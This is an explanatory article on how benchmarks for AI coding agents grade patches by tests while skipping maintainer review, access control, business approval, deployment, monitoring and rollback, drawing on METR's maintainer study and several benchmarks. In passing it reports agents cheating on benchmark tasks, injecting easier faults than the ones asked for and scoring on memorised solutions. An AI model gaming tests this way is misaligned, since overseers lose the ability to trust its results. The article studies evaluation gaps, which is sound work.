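# What software benchmarks for AI agents leave out: maintainer review, access control, deployment, rollback and monitoring

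## What has to happen between a finished patch and software that people can rely on?

Software delivery is the work of taking a change to a program from a request to stable daily use. A programmer writes the change as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Other people then read the patch, decide whether it may go live, release it, watch what it does and sometimes remove it. Each stage, including writing the patch, is a delivery step.

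AI agents now write much of the code. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line and a file editor, in a loop until it stops or runs out of time. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many of the best-known software benchmarks score an attempt by running tests on the patch. How much a reader can infer from these scores about delivered software depends on what happens after the tests.

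### A refund function, from request to upkeep

In a hypothetical online shop, customers who want a refund write to support, support forwards the message to finance, and someone in finance sends the payment by hand. The head of support asks for a button on the order page that refunds some or all of the money through the shop's payment company. A product manager decides whether to build it based on how many refund messages arrive and how long customers wait. The product manager also has to settle what the request leaves open, such as whether staff can refund half an order and whether the delivery charge is refunded too. If nobody answers these questions, whoever writes the code will guess, and the result may be well made but not what the shop needs.

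The developer, human or AI, decides how to build the function based on the request and the existing code. Suppose the shop already has a module that handles payments and records each one in the accounts. A developer who hasn't read that code may call the payment company directly, so the refund goes through but doesn't appear in the accounts.

Automated tests come next. These are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. A server runs them and blocks the change if one fails, so the problems it catches depend on which tests somebody chose to write. For example, a shop's test might refund 30 euros on a 50-euro order and check that 20 remain. If no test tries a second refund of 30, the shop may pay out 60 euros on that order. With no tests at all, the change could break the checkout and nobody would know until customers complained.

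The developer then opens a pull request, which lets others review the proposed change before it is merged into the main version of the codebase. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, decides what to merge. The maintainer has the test results and the patch, remembers why the code is written as it is, and would probably ask why this patch bypasses the payments module. If nobody asks, the shop ends up with two ways of moving money, and every later change has to deal with both.

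Access control is the set of rules, and the code enforcing them, that determines who may do what to which data or system. A security engineer or the owner of the payment system decides whether the patch's access control is adequate. The useful evidence comes from trying to break the rules by logging in as a customer or a warehouse worker and sending the refund command straight to the server. A common fault is a page that hides the refund button from customers while the server accepts the command from anyone with an account. If every functional test runs under a support login, the tests all pass despite this fault, and any customer who finds the command can refund an order.

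Business approval is a separate decision, and the person who makes it may never look at the code. Before a shop releases a refund function, for example, its head of finance might see a demonstration and an estimate of possible fraud, then require a second signature for any refund above 200 euros and bar releases during the year-end accounts. If the shop skips this step, it can release a technically sound function that breaks the shop's own rules for paying out money.

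The change now reaches production, the live system that real users depend on. In a staged rollout, the team releases a change to a small share of traffic first and widens it if measurements stay normal. An engineer might switch the refund function on for 1% of orders, compare errors and payouts with those for the other 99%, and then go on to 10%. The test copy used a fake payment company that answered at once, but the real one sometimes takes twenty seconds, so staff press the button again and the customer is refunded twice. This is a minor problem at 1% of orders, but it would have affected the whole business if the shop had released the function to everyone at once.

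Monitoring measures the live system continuously and alerts a person when a number looks wrong. An engineer on call then decides whether the cause is a fault or just heavy traffic. The double refund is hard to detect because both payments succeed and produce no error message. A graph of server errors stays flat. Only a count of refunds per order reveals the fault, and a shop that doesn't track it may first learn of the problem from the bank.

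The same engineer usually decides whether to roll back, which means returning a live system to an earlier working state after a bad change. The decision is often quick and rests on partial evidence, because waiting costs money. Restoring the old code may be easier than dealing with what the new version has already done. A rollback does not reverse refunds already sent, and if the new version changed how the database stores orders, the old version may not be able to read them. A team that cannot roll back has to write a repair while the losses continue. Once the fault seems gone, the team checks the system under load for a soak period, because some faults return only at busy times, such as the evening rush.

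After that, the function needs maintenance for as long as the shop uses it. The team that owns it decides what to repair or replace based on bug reports, security warnings and notices from suppliers. For example, the payment company may retire an old interface, or the shop may start selling in Swiss francs. Other people set the dates for these changes, and the function will fail if the team hasn't updated it by then.

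Teams reorder and combine these steps, and in a two-person shop one person may hold every role. Correcting a typo on a help page takes few of the steps. But when patches are easier to produce, every later step has more work to handle. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to cope. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue in *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's operations, that human code review cannot grow as fast as the volume of machine-written code.

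### What operators check before they take over a service

At Google, site reliability engineers (SREs) keep important services running. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the production readiness review, which a service must go through before an SRE team accepts responsibility for running it. The review is meant to verify that the service meets accepted standards for operation and to reduce the number and severity of incidents.

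One to three site reliability engineers (SREs) usually conduct the review. They first agree with the developers on a reliability target and on how to handle disruptive design changes. Then they draw up a checklist for the service, analyse the service against it, and read the reports on recent incidents. They check, for example, whether an update affects an unreasonably large part of the system at once, whether the service reports its errors to a central log, and whether every failure that users can see has monitoring and a suitable alert. Both teams then make the agreed improvements. The reviewers train the rest of the SRE team, and responsibility for the service, including access rights, gradually passes to that team. The SREs continue to review new changes.

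None of the sample questions is about whether the code computes the right answer. A refund function could pass every functional test and still fail this review on the first question, because the shop cannot release it to only some customers.

The review applies to a whole service, though, and in its basic form to one that is already live. A single new feature more often gets a launch consultation, in which one or two SREs study the design for a few hours and advise on the risky parts. Where SREs join earlier, they may help to set up a "dark launch": the new service receives a share of real traffic alongside the live one, and the team throws its responses away. (For refunds, the team would also have to make sure that no dark request reached the payment company.)

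Google reviews only some of its services this way. Many do not need high reliability, and bringing one service on board typically took two or three SREs six to nine months. That effort pushed the company towards shared frameworks with good practice already built in. The review is therefore better evidence of what experienced operators worry about than of what ordinary companies do. The chapter is also about ten years old. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) completely rewrote the book for *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, but Google's page for the new edition still refers readers to the old chapter on this subject.

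### How teams measure delivery

A readiness review covers one service at one point in time. To track releases over time, many teams use measures from DORA, a research programme that has studied software delivery for over a decade. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines five. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an invented month at the shop.

| Measure | Definition | At the shop |
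|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to version control until it runs in production | Refund function: 3 days |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | 40 in the month |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention | Double refunds: 50 minutes |
| Change failure rate (DORA's term is "change fail rate") | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix | 2 of 40, or 5% |
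| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident in production | 3 of 40, or 7.5% |

DORA groups the first three, including recovery time, as throughput and the last two as instability. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the older "mean time to recover" also counted outages with outside causes, such as a data-centre failure. In 2023 DORA narrowed the metric to failures caused by a change, and in 2024 it added the rework rate. Figures from before and after those dates are not directly comparable.

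DORA finds that speed and stability tend to go together, with top performers doing well on all five measures and low performers doing poorly. Harvey warns against turning the measures into targets, because teams will game them, and against comparing very different applications. The relation between speed and stability may also be weakening somewhat, as DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI adoption to both higher throughput and higher instability.

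All five measures need deployments. Nobody can calculate any of them from a patch that never left a test machine.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark task gives the agent a description of some work and a copy of the code. The agent works in an isolated environment, usually a container, that evaluators can recreate identically for each attempt and that has no connection to any live service. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. A grader then determines whether the attempt succeeded. Graders can be tests, checks on the state of a system, a written rubric, a person or another model. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Pass@1 is the pass rate for single attempts, without choosing the best of several.

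Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 93,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They first kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept the 2,294 tasks that installed properly and had at least one test go from failing to passing.

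One of them, scikit-learn-13328, comes from a machine-learning library. A user reported that HuberRegressor, a tool for fitting a line to data with outliers, crashed on true/false values, while a related tool converts them to numbers. The model under test receives that report and the code from before the repair. It does not receive the human fix or the tests used to grade its answer.

To grade an answer, the evaluation program resets the code to the old version, installs it, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. For this task there is one fail-to-pass test, which feeds true/false data to the tool and failed before the fix. There are also nine pass-to-pass tests, which worked before and have to keep working; they cover matters such as sample weights. In general, if F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests,

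resolved = 1 if every test in F and P passes, otherwise 0

pass rate = number of resolved tasks ÷ number of tasks

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) used the official evaluation service and counted a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch as the same failure.

Claude 2, a model from 2023, passed all ten tests on the scikit-learn task in SWE-bench by writing its own conversion function. The human fix used an option that the library's existing input check already had for this purpose. Jimenez and colleagues remark that Claude 2's solution is clumsy, but both solutions get the same score. These results came before the agents. Claude 2 wrote each patch in one go, without tools, and solved only 1.96% of SWE-bench when it had to work from automatically retrieved files.

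An agent's score depends a good deal on its harness. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite Claude 3.7's score rising from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers had screened out faulty ones. Brand and Denain also point out that grading runs only the tests in the files that the human pull request touched. For the scikit-learn task, those are the HuberRegressor tests, so a patch that damaged another part of the library could still pass.

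Graders of this sort reject some correct patches and accept some incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. The company also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on that benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracts the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' main complaint was that the tests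 covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

Better tests would fix much of this, but the benchmark would still cover no more of the process. A SWE-bench task starts with a written request and ends with automated tests. Maintainers merged every human fix in the set, but they never saw the agent's patch. Researchers have studied separately whether maintainers would accept such patches. Nobody tries the new code from an account that shouldn't have access or asks finance about it, and the code never serves live traffic, so there is nothing to monitor or roll back. Other benchmarks go further on some of these steps. So if an agent wrote the shop's refund function and the agent's developer quoted a pass rate of 80%, the head of finance would need to know which step the score stops at before trusting the function with the shop's money.

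## Which delivery steps do benchmarks grade, and why are the others missing?

Most software benchmarks grade a patch only by running tests on it. In the past two years, several groups have built benchmarks for later steps. Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) justify one of these, *APEX-SWE*, by citing a survey by the market-research firm IDC. It found that developers spent only 16% of their time writing application code and the rest on work such as deployment, monitoring, security and debugging.

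### Nine benchmarks, step by step

APEX-SWE has 200 scored tasks. Half are integration tasks, in which the agent connects several services, such as a customer database, a web shop and an imitation of Amazon's cloud. The other half are observability tasks, in which the agent reads logs and chat messages about a fault and repairs the code. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has about 700 Java and Go tasks on building software, monitoring it, resolving issues and writing tests. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers maintaining machine-learning systems.

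In three more benchmarks, the agent mostly has to repair a running system that is broken. SREGym has 90 tasks on Kubernetes, a system that runs an application as many containers and restarts the ones that fail. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 12 infrastructure tasks, some on physical servers. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, created by injecting faults into three applications.

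The table uses four labels:

- Graded: the agent carries out the step on real code or a running system, and the result counts towards the score.
- Simulated: only a stand-in counts towards the score, such as a scripted log or a file that names the version to roll back to.
- Possible, ungraded: the agent could take the step, or the evaluators look at it, but the score does not depend on it.
- Absent: the published description contains no such step.

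| Benchmark | Code change | Maintainer review | Access control | Business approval | Deployment | Monitoring and repair | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Graded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Graded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Terminal-Bench | By task | Absent | By task | Absent | By task | By task | By task |
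| APEX-SWE | Graded | Possible, ungraded | Simulated | Absent | Simulated | Simulated | Absent |
| DevOps-Gym | Graded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Simulated | Graded | Absent |
| MLOps-Bench | Graded | Absent | Absent | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| SREGym | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible, ungraded | Graded | Possible, ungraded |
| InfraBench | Absent | Absent | Possible, ungraded | Absent | Graded | Graded | Possible, ungraded |
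| Incident-Arena | Possible, ungraded | Absent | Graded | Absent | Possible, ungraded | Graded | Possible, ungraded |

The rows for the two SWE-bench sets, Terminal-Bench and SREGym are less detailed than the others because they are based on short descriptions in the papers on APEX-SWE, InfraBench and Incident-Arena. Terminal-Bench fits the scheme badly because its container tasks vary and each has its own check on the final state. A step marked "absent" may still exist. Fu and colleagues, who compare twelve other benchmarks with their own, make the same point and describe a step missing from a paper as "not stated". FrontierCode, which concerns maintainer review, has no row. All nine benchmarks in the table leave maintainer review out of their scores.

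Access control means something different in each row that has it. In Incident-Arena, the agent has narrow permissions and fails the task if it changes a setting outside the permitted list. In InfraBench, the agent has full administrator rights. A language model later searches the recorded commands for risky ones, but its findings do not change the score. (Fu and colleagues say in their comparison that success in InfraBench depends on such a judge, but Gao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, say that check programs set the score.) In APEX-SWE, the agent has to log in to each service with credentials that it reads from its environment. Kottamasu and colleagues describe no test that logs in as someone without permission. A security engineer would use such a test to find, for example, a refund command that any customer can send.

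No benchmark in the table grades rollback, except possibly in individual Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent in SREGym or Incident-Arena may well repair a service by restoring an old setting, but the checks only test whether the service has recovered. Rollback checks are part of a planned extension to InfraBench. None of the benchmark descriptions includes a staged rollout.

### Names that promise more than the tasks

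Tang and colleagues call DevOps-Gym the first end-to-end benchmark for the core workflows of DevOps, the combined work of developing, releasing and running software. Of its roughly 700 tasks, 620 involve resolving issues or generating tests, and these closely resemble SWE-bench tasks. About 50 concern builds and about 30 concern monitoring. In a monitoring task, a server runs in a container, either with a fault such as a memory leak or with no fault. The agent watches the server with ordinary system tools and writes the type of fault to a file. An automated check then compares that entry with the right answer.

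A few end-to-end tasks combine the stages. The agent repairs a broken build, finds a fault in the running program, fixes the code and writes a test for the fix, but the task ends without a release of the repaired version. No task in any category grades a staged rollout, a rollback or a review of access rights. The closest thing to a release is a build task in which the agent writes the packaging configuration for Caddy, a web server. The configuration must be valid, and a trial build must produce working programs for several operating systems. The instructions keep releases in draft mode so that nothing is published by accident.

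Kottamasu and colleagues describe their observability tasks as debugging production failures. The bugs come from real open-source projects, but engineers wrote the logs, mixing 10–20 lines of symptoms into 500–1,000 lines of normal operation. The agent has to find the symptoms in these logs, but it never has to notice a problem as it develops. Its score depends on tests of its patch. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 31.7% of these tasks, the best result among the eleven models in the March 2026 version. On integration tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 50.7%. Just over half of the integration failures came from agents that did not check their own work. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a stock alert that listed three products when six were running low, and did not compare the two counts.

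"Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to the screening of the tasks, not of the agents' patches. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes SWE-Bench Pro as an attempt at more realistic, enterprise-level issues. Those issues may well be harder, but Kottamasu and colleagues class both benchmarks as bug fixing in a single repository, so SWE-Bench Pro adds no delivery step. Gao and colleagues designed InfraBench's checks to cover the "full lifecycle", from first recovery to decommissioning, but only one of the 12 tasks is a deployment, and all the cleanup results come from two tasks.

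### MLOps-Bench: production steps as code

MLOps-Bench is the only benchmark in the table that covers business approval, but its approval, deployment, monitoring and rollback steps are all simulated. MLOps is the work of keeping a machine-learning model in service by preparing its data, retraining it, supplying its predictions to users and noticing when they get worse. Tran and colleagues at Oracle built the benchmark's 212 tasks from 31 public repositories and divided the tasks almost evenly among seven categories.

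| Category | Tasks | What a task may require |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 31 | Reject faulty records before they reach the model |
| Feature engineering | 30 | Compute the model's inputs the same way in training and in use |
| Model training | 29 | Save a record of settings and results with each model |
| Model serving | 31 | Handle malformed requests for predictions |
| Monitoring | 31 | Report measurements and set alert thresholds |
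| Release automation and governance | 31 | Block a release that fails a check |
| End-to-end | 29 | Carry data or decisions across at least two stages |

An AI pipeline wrote the tasks. It froze a copy of each repository, looked for evidence of a stage, such as training scripts or monitoring code, and wrote a request tied to that evidence. It then produced a correct solution and a plausible faulty one, for example a release check that never fails, and wrote the tests last. Tran and colleagues accepted a task only if the correct solution passed every test and the faulty one failed at least one of the new tests for the intended reason.

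As in SWE-bench, a solution must pass every hidden test. The tests must not depend on any external service. Reviewers compared ten of the test suites with the written requirements and found that nine covered them fully.

In one task, which involves a system that forecasts hospital waiting times, the agent has to write a release contract, a file that links the data version and the model version to a rollback target and an approval status. Its code must then decide whether the release is blocked, approved or "canary only", meaning released to a small share of traffic. The task mentions nearly every step that the SWE-bench tasks leave out, but nobody at the hospital approves anything, no traffic arrives, and there is no live model to roll back. The tests can establish that the agent built a sound release check, but not that the file's assumptions about the people and systems involved would hold.

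Tran and colleagues used 25 tasks for development and reported results on the other 187. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.2% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 25.0–43.1%) and passing 68.7% of the individual tests. In a simpler harness, GPT-5.5 completed only 16.9% of the tasks. Claude Code completed 19.4% with Opus 4.6 and 16.5% with Sonnet 4.6. More than half of Codex's failures were code that ran but did the wrong thing, and most of the others were broken imports or missing dependencies.

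The coding agents did best on the monitoring and end-to-end tasks. In DevOps-Gym, by contrast, the best agent named the fault in only about a fifth of the monitoring tasks. The DevOps-Gym models were older, which may explain some of the gap. The tasks also differ, and an agent that can write code to raise an alarm may still be poor at watching a server for ten minutes. Tran and colleagues warn against taking success on their benchmark to mean that an agent is ready for deployment without human review.

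### Attempts to use real company work

Tasks written by a pipeline tend to be neater than the ones engineers get. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its tasks from requests that developers at Meta typed to a coding assistant. Each of the 132 tasks in the resulting benchmark, Harvest, consists of a developer's exact request and tests for the change that Meta merged in response. The evaluators remove that change from the current code, give the agent the request and run the tests. Average solve rates for the five models tested ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

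The requests are real, but the benchmark still grades solutions by running tests, as is usual. Half of the tasks have just one test that must go from failing to passing, and Jha and colleagues call passing the tests "a necessary, not sufficient" sign of a correct change. The filters also removed many of the tens of thousands of candidate changes. They excluded requests about documentation or the look of a page because tests cannot judge them, and also excluded vague requests and work that took several rounds of conversation. Product managers and maintainers spend much of their time on these kinds of work.

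Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, every invoice is going out without tax, and billing reopens on Monday. The agent has to work out which customers owe tax and file each settled sale with a tax service. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest resolution rate of eight configurations, at 38.8% over eight runs per task. The services, including the one labelled "production", run in a sandbox, so no customer receives a wrong invoice. Because there are only ten tasks, one unusually easy or hard task can move a score by up to ten points.

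*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) takes another 298 tasks from recorded coding sessions and uses a language model's rating of code quality alongside the tests. All three projects improve the request that starts the process but leave the later steps mostly unchanged.

### Why the later steps are missing

Evaluators want to repeat a test and get roughly the same result. Tang and colleagues left out release automation and infrastructure management because both depend heavily on outside systems that keep changing, such as cloud services. At Meta, internal code search works only on recent versions of the code and some command-line tools expire after 30 days, so Jha and colleagues cannot simply rerun last year's tests on last year's code. Instead, they rebuild the benchmark at intervals. A benchmark can still use a running system and get repeatable results. Fu and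 colleagues do this by fixing the exact version of every component and starting a fresh Kubernetes cluster for each attempt. A repeatable benchmark could therefore include a staged rollout on generated traffic, though it could not use the open internet or a live cloud account.

The work of building such an environment is probably a bigger obstacle. Tang and colleagues report that an expert needed more than ten hours to reproduce and validate a single build or monitoring problem. Bug reports rarely say which versions and settings caused the fault, and about 40% of the build problems first selected took several rounds to reproduce reliably. Coding agents helped only a little, because they tended to inject an easier error in place of the reported one. At ten hours each, 620 tasks would take one person about three years of full-time work. The benchmarks' sizes reflect this difficulty. SWE-bench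 drew 2,294 tasks from existing pull requests, while Incident-Arena has 20 tasks and InfraBench has 12. Small sets also make scores less precise. GPT-6 Astra repaired 59% of incidents in Incident-Arena, with a 95% interval from 43% to 74%.

Many later steps also have no single right answer. After two double payments, one engineer might roll back the refund function, while another might switch it off only for large orders. Both may be right, depending on what the shop can afford. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between coding benchmarks and agents' work, describes the underlying problem as stating what a system should do in terms an automated grader can apply "without prescribing how". Evaluators can often avoid this problem for repairs by testing how the system behaves afterwards and accepting any method that works, but they need a person or a model to judge matters such as whether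 code is fit to maintain.

Models are unreliable judges. When Fu and colleagues had several models search the same 2,272 attempts for signs of cheating, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% of them and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. Kottamasu and colleagues have a model rate robustness and style but keep the ratings out of the leaderboard. These ratings often differ from the test results. Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75% for quality on integration tasks but passed 18.3% of them. A benchmark designer who wants a score that nobody can dispute will leave out steps that a model would have to judge.

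Time also limits what benchmarks can grade. A memory leak can take days to bring down a server, so Tang and colleagues designed their injected faults to show within 5–15 minutes. APEX-SWE and Incident-Arena give the agent up to an hour, and InfraBench typically allows half an hour. Incident-Arena's soak period after a repair lasts 180 seconds, which is long enough to catch a repair that fails immediately under load but would miss a fault that returns with the evening rush or at the end of the financial year. Longer runs are possible, but they multiply the cost of every attempt. The measures teams use for delivery, such as the change failure rate, need weeks of releases.

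Money and engineering can reduce all of these obstacles, but they cannot put real users or accountable people into a sandbox. A load generator can send thousands of refund requests, but it won't reproduce an impatient user's second click unless somebody has programmed it to. Approval is even harder to simulate, because a model playing the head of finance can ask sensible questions but faces no consequences if the answer is wrong. The real head of finance has to explain the losses to the owners, which is a large part of why that person's approval is worth having. Companies can test agents on real users by giving two groups different versions and comparing the results. As Jha and colleagues point out, such a test takes weeks and may give some users a worse product. Other laboratories also cannot rerun it as they could a benchmark.

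### When a narrow benchmark is enough

Nobody faults a thermometer for failing to measure blood pressure, and a benchmark designer can fairly say the same about a test of patches. How far the defence goes depends on what the reader wants from the score. If only patches that pass the tests go any further, then

share delivered = share that passes the tests × share of those that survives the later steps

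A patch benchmark estimates the first factor, which may be all a buyer needs to compare two models. Suppose agent A passes 80% of the tasks and agent B passes 70%. If 90% of each agent's passing patches survive the later steps, A delivers 72% of the tasks and B delivers 63%, so the benchmark ranks them correctly. But if only 60% of A's passing patches survive and 75% of B's do, A delivers 48% and B delivers 52.5%, so the benchmark ranks them incorrectly.

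So the defence holds for comparing models when their patches do about equally well later on. The models must also be tested on the same tasks with a comparable harness, and the gap between their scores must be larger than chance would explain. Jha and colleagues use Harvest this way. They ran each model three times and found the top three within about one percentage point of each other, so they advise against choosing among those three on the score alone. The two weaker models trailed by clear margins, which is useful to know before a company switches assistants.

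It is unclear whether models do equally well on other steps, but some evidence suggests they do not. In APEX-SWE, DeepSeek V3.2 came last of eleven models on integration and sixth on observability. Grok 4 passed 36.3% of the integration tasks and 5.7% of the observability tasks. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence that gains on one coding task may not transfer to related ones, and recommends choosing a benchmark based on the work a team plans to delegate.

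The defence is much weaker when a score is used to predict delivered work, because the second factor is missing. Even Harvest's 58.2% applies only to requests that survived the filters, and Jha and colleagues expect those to be cleaner and better specified than Meta's ordinary traffic. The online shop could reasonably use such a score to choose an agent for its bug fixes. But to estimate how many of the agent's changes would still be running a month later, it would need its own records of what reviewers rejected and what engineers had to withdraw.

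## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass the tests?

A maintainer is usually the first person who can reject a patch that passes the tests, for example because the shop's refund function bypasses the payments module. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after correcting for the reviewers' inconsistency.

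### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The models passed about the same share of the 95 tasks as of all 500, so the sample was probably not unusually hard or easy.

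METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted the patch or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed. When they requested changes, they gave a main reason. They also rated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable.

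The main analysis counts patches that failed the tests as refused, which assumes that the tests never reject a patch a maintainer would accept. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit of the tasks its o3 model struggled with found far more faulty tests. If the tests reject more good patches than METR estimates, the true gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is somewhat smaller than reported.

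### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Two competent maintainers can disagree about the same patch. To measure this, METR gave the reviewers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without saying that they were the merged versions. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the most that any author could expect from these reviewers, and divides by it:

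corrected acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the corrected rate is 50%. The test score needs no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the correction, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than acceptance rates. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, was 2.7 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the five models averaged about 58% on the tests, and that their average acceptance rate was about 23% before the correction and 33% after it.

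Dividing by 0.68 is a reasonable but rough correction. It assumes that reviewers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they wrongly accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw 34% would correspond to a true rate of about 41%, instead of 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's error estimates leave that uncertainty out. A simple 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. There is a gap under all of these assumptions, but its size is less certain than the precise estimate of 24.2 points implies.

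Most of the human patches that the maintainers refused were nearly good enough. On average, the reviewers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way there as acceptable. The models' corrected scores were still only about half their test scores, so objections to minor details cannot explain the whole gap.

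The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether its larger gap reflects a strict project or a strict reviewer.

METR also examined whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance rates was narrowing with newer models. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and five models are too few to show whether the gap is growing.

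The choice of grader matters even more for estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths.

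### What the reviewers objected to

The maintainers sorted most of their refusals into three categories, which were poor code quality, damage to other code and failure of the core function. They left the rest uncategorized. Poor quality covers code that is wordy or ignores the project's conventions. The other two categories are defects in patches that passed every test. Some defects like these were to be expected, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix touched.

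The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more patches that passed the tests even though their core function was wrong. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often, but acceptance barely rose because many of the additional passing patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

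METR lists several ways its review differed from normal code review. The old copies of the projects could not run the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request, so reviewers saw no test or formatting results. METR told them only that the patch had passed a set of tests. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch already in the project. Agents had one attempt and could not respond to reviewers' comments. All the patches came from one benchmark and one harness, and the newest model dates from September 2025.

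Some of these departures hurt the agents and others helped them. The agents had no second attempt, which counted against them, but the maintainers also overlooked missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to write. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's solutions, and a model that has memorized the merged fix is more likely to write a patch that the people who merged it would accept.

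The March study grew out of a smaller one from August 2025, in which METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source libraries. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, and three lacked adequate documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task. The estimate is rough and came from people who did not maintain the code, but it suggests that an unmergeable patch can still save work.

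### FrontierCode: a maintainer's judgment as a rubric

Hiring maintainers to read every patch from every new model is slow and expensive. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to collect maintainers' judgment once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the first version's 150 tasks, drawn from 36 projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

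For every task, the developer lists what a patch must do before it could be merged. Some of these criteria are blockers, faults that would stop a maintainer from merging. The rest are marks of quality, such as readable code, that would not hold up a merge on their own. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For the refund function, an invented rubric might look like this:

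| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can refund part of an order | Yes | 40 | Met | Met |
| The code uses the existing payments module | Yes | 30 | Met | Missed |
| The patch includes a test that fails on the old code | No | 20 | Met | Met |
| Names follow the project's style | No | 10 | Missed | Met |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **0%** |

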